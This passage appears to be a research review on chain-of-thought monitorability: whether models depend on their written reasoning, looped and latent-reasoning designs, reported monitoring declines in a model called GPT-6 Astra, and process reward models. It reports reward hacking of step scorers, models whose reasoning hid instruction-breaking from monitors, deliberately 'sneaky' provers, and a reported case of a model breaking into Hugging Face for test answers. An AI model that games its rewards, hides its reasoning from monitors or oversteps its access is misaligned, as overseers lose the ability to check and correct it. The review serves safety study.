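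Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters through 800 steps of training. They put misleading hints in questions and had another model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when this monitor catches most answers that followed a hint and rarely flags others. Within the first 300 steps, the score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. According to Xiong and colleagues, Yanda Chen's team also saw early improvement followed by a plateau or decline in 2025.

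The early figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they use the best score within the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would put some scores above the starting point. The type of training data also mattered greatly. Training on instructions with checkable constraints helped most, while training the larger model on science questions slightly lowered its science score and lowered its code score much more.

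Xiong and colleagues don't attribute the gains to greater reliance on the reasoning. Scores were higher when the models' outputs had become more predictable, and when both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the question. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was negatively correlated with the score. The researchers warn that a model could do well on this test by attending closely to the prompt, including the hint, while its answer still bypassed the reasoning. They also tested whether changing the reasoning's conclusion changed the answer. For the larger model, this measure rose and fell with the monitor's score on most tasks, which is better evidence of a link. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

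### Why the results differ

The choice of task explains part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained on each kind of puzzle separately, including many where the model could get some answers right by guessing from the question. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics, and Yu and colleagues also got positive results on MATH.

The models' starting skill matters at least as much. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to calculate probabilities in networks of ten variables. Before training, all three tried to work through the calculation. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded, and after training it often gave an answer without calculating. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models moved towards eliminating one or two variables at a time, which leads to fewer errors than computing one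 large sum. Training rewarded all three for correct answers and the right format, but only the larger models calculated well enough to benefit from working through the problem.

Xiong and colleagues' models were small but had already learned to write long reasoning before the experiment, so they are more like Yu and colleagues' models after the worked examples than like the ones that collapsed. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found a related effect in Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in thinking mode. A single update based only on whether answers were right shifted the model's internal activations towards that mode, because the advantages favoured outputs with explicit reasoning.

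The measures can also move in opposite directions under the same kind of training. On competition mathematics, CIR more than doubled in Yu and colleagues' experiment, while the effect of random reasoning fell from 90.2% to 72.9% in Fu and colleagues'. A model could produce both results if it came to need more written steps but also got better at ignoring or repairing bad ones. Xiong and colleagues' monitor score concerns hints, so it need not change with either measure.

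Larger models can still write reasoning that doesn't match what they do if the reward conflicts with the stated task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that contradicted their instructions, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning caught only 18% of the outputs that broke the instructions.

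## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

After training on outcomes alone, some of Yu and colleagues' small models wrote reasoning that made no difference to their answers. This cannot happen when a task requires more dependent steps than the network can perform internally, because the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to solve the task reliably.

### Why a network runs out of steps

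A network has a fixed number of layers, and a longer prompt only gives it more positions to process in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between width and depth. More input makes the computation wider, and only a token that the model writes and then reads back makes it deeper.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt gives a long list of instructions for rearranging them.

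| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second cups | B A C D E |
| Move the first cup to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the second and fourth cups | A E D C B |

A model that writes the row after each instruction only has to apply one instruction to the latest row. Each written row enters the network at the bottom layer, so every new forward pass has all its layers available for the next step. Given a thousand instructions, this model writes a thousand easy lines, while a model that has to answer immediately must combine all the instructions in a single pass.

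Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They compared transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. Circuits in the class AC⁰ have a depth that stays the same as the input grows, and use NOT gates along with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. A larger class, TC⁰, adds gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers at a fixed precision, then without written steps it can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰.

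With *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. In Li and colleagues' construction, each token the model writes is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer combines them.

A very short text adds nothing in this sense. If a model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A wide circuit could try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This would take more gates but hardly any more depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that the number of written steps must grow faster than the logarithm of the input length before the model can solve problems outside AC⁰ or TC⁰.

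The cup problem is outside AC⁰. It is also outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than the class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as Li and colleagues assume. When they trained small transformers on the problem without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. The models may have failed because, without written steps, they had less to learn from. To rule that out, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict every intermediate result without letting them read their own predictions. This was enough for adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, at moderate lengths, but not for the permutations.

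He and colleagues start from a model that already solves a task with written reasoning and ask how much it would lose without it. They call the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach the task's ceiling. If someone replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question, then

accuracy without the reasoning ≤ ceiling

and the model loses at least the difference between its original accuracy and the ceiling. One of their tasks is to multiply a long list of elements from A₅, a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Its ceiling for long lists is the accuracy of guessing, 1 in 60, so a model that is always right with its reasoning would lose about 98 percentage points. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write the running product solved lists of 8 to 128 elements and fell to guessing when the researchers erased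 the text. Transformers trained without written steps solved only short lists, and extra layers increased the length they could handle.

On long lists, the content of a model's text is strictly necessary, because no training method can produce a model that keeps its accuracy without it. The theorem does not require the text to be valid or readable. It also doesn't imply screening off, because the pass that produces the answer still has access to the question.

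### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, so they don't settle whether a particular network can answer a particular question. In the cup problem, for example, a network can combine instructions in pairs, turning the first and second into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on. Each round halves the number of instructions, so ten rounds reduce a thousand to one, and twenty rounds reduce a million to one. A network with a few layers for each round could do all of this in one forward pass, if it had learned the method. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which studies questions that chain several facts together, notes that this kind of theory does not establish how quickly the number of layers must grow with the number of facts.

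Many tasks aren't serial in this sense. Li and colleagues point out that TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so in theory no multiplication needs written working, even if the product has a hundred digits. Models do better with working because they haven't learned to multiply large numbers without it, and further training could change that.

Nobody knows how much competition mathematics a model can do without writing out its reasoning. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models clearly used their written reasoning, but the drop doesn't show that they needed it. In the experiments with small transformers, models trained to write steps could only guess without them, even on the tasks that required the least serial computation, because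 they had never learned to work without them. Shuffling the sentences of the larger models' reasoning didn't lower accuracy, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The last pass could evidently pick out the result without following the argument in order.

Written steps can also help for reasons unrelated to depth. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a model that has to infer a pattern from examples in its prompt. For example, a switch with two positions might stay where it is with probability 0.9 at each of five steps. After one step, the probability that it is in its original position exceeds the probability that it is in the other by 0.8. After five steps, the gap is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The number of examples needed to tell which position is more likely rises with the inverse square of the gap, so about six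 times as many are needed if they show only the final position. Examples that show every step have a further advantage only if the rule is the same at every step, because each example then shows the rule five times. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that written reasoning helps most on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with modest or mixed effects elsewhere.

The theory guarantees that some tasks require written reasoning once they are long enough, but it has little bearing on most questions people ask a model. For those, researchers have to measure how much the model can work out without writing it down.

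### Better prediction, less need for text

A base model is a network that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The usual measure of its quality is perplexity. If the model gives the tokens that actually appear in a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

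OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that models with lower base-model perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect indicators of how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

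The link with perplexity probably exists because much human writing gives results without the working. To predict the last four digits of "47 × 36 = 1692", a network has to find the product within a few forward passes, so a network that can multiply silently will predict such text better. If so, developers have always been training silent computation by trying to lower perplexity, without any reward for hiding it.

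draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models can do without written reasoning. The post urges every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't isolate the cause, because lower perplexity usually comes with more layers, more parameters and more training data. For someone who relies on models needing their text, however, the cause matters less than the direction, since developers are unlikely to stop improving any of these.

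### Loops instead of text

Looped models add serial computation without adding text or parameters. An ordinary network sends each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped network repeats the same stack several times before it produces a token. If a network has 24 layers and runs through them four times, each token passes through the equivalent of 96 layers.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of looped models, Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Both kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping didn't help them store more facts. The looped models were better at combining facts, including on questions that take several steps.

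Ouro can also stop early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small component gives a probability of stopping. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the total probability of having stopped is 0.1 after one loop, 0.55 after two and 0.91 after three. The model stops once this total reaches a set threshold, so it stops after the second loop if the threshold is 0.5 and after the third if it is 0.9. Training would otherwise push the model to use every loop on every token, so Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the stopping points spread out.

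This is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in its internal states. Another design, Coconut, feeds the network's last internal state back in as the next input, where a written token would normally go. The model can then take many steps in sequence without choosing a word for any of them.

Ouro's four loops are a fixed number, so He and colleagues' ceiling still applies to it. But if the number of loops can grow with the problem, the argument from fixed depth no longer holds. In the cup problem, a network that completed one round of pairing per loop could handle a thousand instructions in ten loops. For a model like Coconut, the theory implies at most that long calculations need a chain of internal states, not that they need text.

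Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's successive internal states agree with its final outputs better than written reasoning usually does, and they describe this as greater causal faithfulness. That may be true in the sense of necessity, but it is little use to readers, because the states are long lists of numbers and readers would need a way to translate them before checking the steps.

### GPT-6 Astra

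These questions became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that when Astra misbehaved in tests, its reasoning contained less evidence of the misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI warned that if later models showed similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not intend for Astra to write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer.

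Most of what is known about the architecture comes from others. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Later accounts identify the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. Mills writes that OpenAI disputes The Information's report. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, treats the use of recurrent depth as established but says that Astra uses only a little of it and that OpenAI considers its effect on monitoring minimal. In December, draganover still called Astra only "reportedly" a looped model.

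Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the reasoning text. According to the LessWrong post, intelligence probably does not explain all of it. The post's main evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps, measured by how long a person would need to solve it. Based on Astra's general abilities, the post's expected figure was 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI's September estimate was about 30 minutes.

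That gap is suggestive, but AISI warned that the figure might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the test problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. OpenAI later found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, which makes the critics' suspicion more plausible but doesn't show that looping caused the jump in Astra.

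Other critics focused less on the cause. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Mills that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal" than a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The commentator Rob Wiblin accused OpenAI of destroying the only meaningful safety assurance available in order to stay competitive.

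Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with the critics about the trend. He told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". According to the LessWrong post, the same essay makes clear that this monitoring remains OpenAI's main bet. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called this monitoring fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Avoiding looped designs would not be enough to preserve monitoring if his explanation for Astra is right, because any more intelligent model would have less need to write out its reasoning.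 On the critics' account, part of the loss was a choice that developers could agree not to make.

AISI published more results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on these results by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra worked without writing any steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

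Both times estimate difficulty for people, and they don't translate into a number of dependent steps. A student might spend half an hour searching for an idea that the network recalls at once, leaving only a short calculation. So the result doesn't conflict with the theory, and it doesn't imply that Astra could silently follow a thousand cup instructions. The September warning about familiar problems may also apply to the December figure. Even so, the rise is more than sixfold, so the trend would still be steep if part of it were an artefact.

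### When the need for text disappears

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its work on problems that required written reasoning. The researchers gave Astra mathematical side tasks to solve while it worked on something else. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw all its reasoning and actions, and knew to look for unrelated mathematics, detected this side work every time. OpenAI concluded that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely confined to tasks that a model can do without written reasoning.

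The LessWrong post objects that text can be useful without being revealing. Someone plotting a revolution might keep train times and prices in a notebook that the secret police read, but never write down the plan. Similarly, a model might need text for a long calculation but decide the calculation's purpose without writing it down. Its answer would depend on the text, but the text would leave out what a reader most wants to know.

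What a model can work out without writing it down also changes from one model to the next. According to AISI's figures, no earlier model could solve a problem that would take a student 20 minutes without writing out its steps. Astra no longer has to write them out, though it may still do so and use what it writes. This change can happen without any change to the reward or the style of the reasoning. So even if tests showed that an older model's answers depended on its text, they would have to be repeated on its successor.

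A binding that relies on the model's need to write out its reasoning weakens as models improve, but other bindings need not. A bottleneck still blocks the question when the model gets better at silent reasoning, and a program that checks proofs applies the same rules whether the model found the proof through written steps or silently. Both methods still work once a model can solve the problem silently, though neither guarantees a record of the whole computation.

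## Does rewarding correct steps tie the answer to those steps?

Process supervision gives a model credit for the individual steps of its reasoning. Developers usually collect solutions from a model and split each one into steps, often one per line. People or a program then label each step as good or bad. A second network, called a process reward model, learns to predict these labels so it can score unlabelled solutions. Developers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions or to reward the model in reinforcement learning, and some use them to steer a solution while the model is still writing it.

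If a model works out 47 × 36 in three correct lines, a process reward model might give those lines probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 of being right. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply the probabilities, which gives 0.90. If the second line is instead the incorrect "47 × 6 = 272" and gets 0.10, the product falls below 0.1 whatever the third line's probability. An outcome reward would only compare the final number with the correct answer, 1,692.

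### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One version of the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. The researchers count this as process-based because the model is trained to reproduce every step.

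The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% of problems for the outcome-trained version and 22.3% for the imitator. Among solutions that reached the right answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's and 11.4% of the imitator's. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly multiplied 6 by 2, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The gap between the versions is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The rates were 31.7% and 18.0% when one annotator's objection was enough to count as an error, and 7.9% and 4.8% when both had to object.

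Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to choose among the imitator's solutions. The share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with a reward model trained on step labels, and to 4.4% with one trained only to predict whether the final answer was right. This outcome-trained reward model agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that a network can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

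Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4, harder competition problems and far more labels. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K, which covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions end in a wrong answer because the researchers looked for wrong solutions that their latest reward model had rated highly, where it must have missed a mistake.

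To test the finished reward model, Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and graded the solution that the reward model ranked highest. That solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, a higher rate than an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote achieved. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the reward model trained on step labels scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for a majority vote.

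Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the same model wrote all the solutions. The 78.2% comes from choosing better among its samples, which doesn't change how much the answer in each sample depends on the reasoning. The researchers conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their evidence supports this for selecting solutions, but not for training a model to write them.

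### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it *N* times, and checked the *N* answers:

soft label = number of right answers / *N*

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, and 0 otherwise

They used *N* = 8. Here are invented results for 47 × 36:

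| Working so far | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = 1,410 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 47 × 30 = 1,410; 47 × 6 = 282 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 47 × 30 = 1,410; 47 × 6 = 272 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 47 × 30 = 1,410; 47 × 6 = 272; 1,410 + 272 = 1,682 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false line "47 × 6 = 272" gets a hard label of 1 because one continuation repaired the mistake. The addition after it gets 0, even though 1,410 + 272 does equal 1,682. These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the step is valid. Math-Shepherd defines a good step this way and acknowledges that the definition adds some noise. It uses the hard labels for training because they fit more easily into standard software.

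The labels get worse when the model that writes the continuations can find the answer without relying on the written steps. If it can multiply 47 by 36 silently, all eight continuations may end in 1,692 whatever the last line says, and every line gets full marks. This could be common on easy problems. In Jia and Mu's tests on grade-school problems, the small model rarely carried a planted mistake through to its answer, so labels based on its continuations would have marked most of the false steps as correct.

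Unlike Lightman's team, Math-Shepherd used the step scores to train models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When trained with an outcome-trained reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The step scores therefore provided a somewhat better training signal, even though each step's label was computed from final answers.

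### How step scores fail

A reward model can rank ordinary solutions well but judge unusual ones poorly. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a checker can find the errors that people have marked in solutions. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites its main finding, that process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step, according to the same finding. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests such general models. It takes 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people approved every step, and either replaces one step with one that doesn't follow or deletes between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle. The deletions matter because a solution with missing steps may contain no false sentences.

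These benchmarks use fixed texts. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the benchmarks don't test what happens when a model learns to write text that raises the score.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a hard high-school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen reward model checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no mistake.

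Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork reward model had been rewarding by having another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rewording. They attribute the 0.169 drop, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but much of it can't have come from better mathematics either, because accuracy had hardly changed.

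The small model could solve almost none of these problems before training, so it had little chance of earning a high score with correct solutions. A stronger model, or one also rewarded for right answers, might not have collapsed. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding a hundred tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", raised the small Skywork reward model's score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same search failed against the Qwen reward model, even though the model trained against it had learned to get high scores with one empty sentence, so a reward model's resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

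*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also finds step scores easier to game than rewards based on known answers, because models can add long but empty intermediate steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives the scores a smaller role, using them to discard training samples in which the quality of the reasoning doesn't match the correctness of the answer.

### Checking steps against known facts

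In some domains, a program can look up whether a step is true, which removes the learned judge. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this for chess. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis compares three candidate moves, states which pieces they capture and the chance of winning after each, and then names the best move. Because the format is fixed, a program can extract every claim and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The reward was

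reward = format + quality of the move + λ × weighted average of the claim scores

where λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights shifted during training towards the kinds of claim that the model got wrong most often.

| Training | Best move found | Chosen move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| … then outcome reward | 53.4% | 72.1% |
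| … then outcome and claim rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| … then outcome reward | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| … then outcome and claim rewards | 54.5% | 98.5% |

With the outcome reward alone, the Llama model found the best move more than twice as often as before, but it contradicted its own analysis on almost 70% of positions. Its moves evidently did not come from the win rates it wrote down. The claim rewards removed nearly all of these contradictions without reducing accuracy, and the win rates also became more accurate. A much smaller model showed the same pattern on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 76% with or without the extra rewards, but 91% of its arithmetic steps were correct with them, compared with 66% without. The final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion 89% of the time with the extra rewards and 62% without, although the researchers had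 rewarded that agreement directly.

Question answering shows similar contradictions. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model sometimes reasoned that it had found enough evidence, then refused to answer because it had found none. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that implies the final decision, as judged by a separate language model. *GRACE* (2026) measures whether steps are faithful to a supplied text. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answers alone lowered its faithfulness score from about 68 to 64, while adding a process reward raised both the score and the quality of the answers. Two language models judged the steps, so the scores measure how well the steps match the supplied text, not what the model used to reach its answer.

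### Checkers that explain themselves

Most open-ended reasoning has no equivalent of Stockfish, so developers have tried to build better judges. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 process reward model that writes out its reasons before it labels a step, so its output can identify the error as well as lower the score.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole proofs. Its checker lists the flaws in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. During training, the checker got a higher reward the closer its score was to an expert's. But it could still earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to rate whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied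 the reward by its rating. The average quality rating of the first checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second checker also supplied these quality ratings, so they may be somewhat too high.

The model that writes the proofs learned to check them too. After each proof it wrote its own analysis and score, and apart from a formatting check its reward was

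reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of own analysis

If a proof deserves 0 and the model rates it 0 with an accurate analysis, the model gets a reward of 0.24. If it rates the same proof as perfect, it gets nothing. A correct proof with an accurate analysis gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward by finding and fixing flaws before it submits the proof.

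When the researchers ran it at length, keeping 64 candidate proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times per round, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own checker.

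Proofs partly avoid the problem of tying an answer to its reasoning, because the proof is the answer. A reader who has checked the proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. This helps little with questions such as which of two drugs to prescribe, where the reader can't check every step and wants to know what decided the answer.

### Training against a dishonest prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a checker harder to fool by training it against a model rewarded for fooling it. The checker was a small language model trained to predict whether a solution to a grade-school problem was right. A much larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions and was instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover was rewarded for right answers that the checker rated as likely to be right, and the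 sneaky prover for wrong answers that it rated that way. In each round, the researchers trained a new checker on earlier provers' solutions, then trained the prover against that checker.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate but began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. Hired readers who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct did noticeably worse on this prover's solutions than on those from before training. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. They ended up as readable as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for readers to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

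The checker had to be the right size. With about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, it became harder to fool over successive rounds. A checker the same size as the prover didn't become more robust, and one with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable. Even in the successful runs, soundness remained approximate because the researchers could try only particular attacks.

Training for readable solutions also lowers accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report Kirchner's accuracy as about 60% with the game and 80% with training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap a legibility tax. They suspected it arose because one text had to be both the model's working and an explanation for the reader, and proposed that one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. This would also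 avoid training the working itself to be readable, which might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built this version with small models. They trained a solver on correctness, then a translator that rewrites the solver's solution so a checker can follow it. The translator's solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Translation lost almost no accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the text easier to check. They also note that their ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

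The translator ended on the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness. But the solver had produced that answer before the translator started writing, so the readable text played no part in producing it, though it can justify the answer and help someone catch a mistake. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit by defining legibility as letting a reader check a solution, regardless of how the prover reasoned about it.

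### Full marks for silent work

A score based only on the question and the text must be the same for identical texts. The model that computes 47 × 36 silently and then writes three correct lines therefore scores as well as the one that gets its answer from those lines. Even a formal proof checker would approve both. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) goes further and treats step-level supervision as meaningful only to the extent that it tracks computation that affects the answer.

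Step scores rule out some shortcuts. If the model writes a correct total of 1,692 and then copies 1,682 from the note, a checker that counts the answer as a step will reject the answer because it doesn't follow from the working. If the note is right and the model copies it after nonsensical working, an outcome reward gives full credit, but a step score doesn't. Both shortcuts leave a visible error in the text, but a model that computes the answer silently and writes valid working does not.

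The best argument that it does is that training may lead the model to use the steps because that is the easiest way to get the answer. When the steps of a multiplication are reliably correct, the model only has to copy the last total, which takes far less computation than multiplying again. Outcome training went wrong in Yu and colleagues' small models because the models' reasoning was too poor to be worth using, and step rewards address that problem. In chess, once a model has written down three accurate win rates, picking the highest is much easier than evaluating the position again.

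Yu and colleagues' remedy supports this reply, because CIR rose when their small models imitated worked solutions before outcome training. Uesato and colleagues count this kind of imitation as process supervision, so in that broad sense Yu and colleagues measured the answer's dependence on the steps after process supervision and found that it increased. But nobody scored the steps these models wrote themselves, and Yu and colleagues had chosen tasks on which answering directly mostly failed.

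The reply is weaker when the model can also answer without the steps. If a strong model has already computed that 47 × 36 is 1,692 by the time it has read the question, copying the total from its working earns no extra reward, so neither an outcome reward nor a step reward trains it to copy. The steps would then probably be correct, but the answer would depend little on them, first on easy problems and later on harder ones as models improve.

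No one appears to have tested whether this happens after training on step scores. Uesato's team had people judge the steps, the Math-Shepherd experiments measured accuracy, and Kirchner's readers judged whether solutions were right. Kim and colleagues came closest with their chess models, but when a move agrees with the written win rates, the model may have based the move on those numbers, or it may have chosen the move first and then given it the highest number. Swapping the highest win rate with another before the model names its move would distinguish these cases, because a model that relies on the numbers would then choose the other move.

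## Can training penalise answers that bypass the reasoning?

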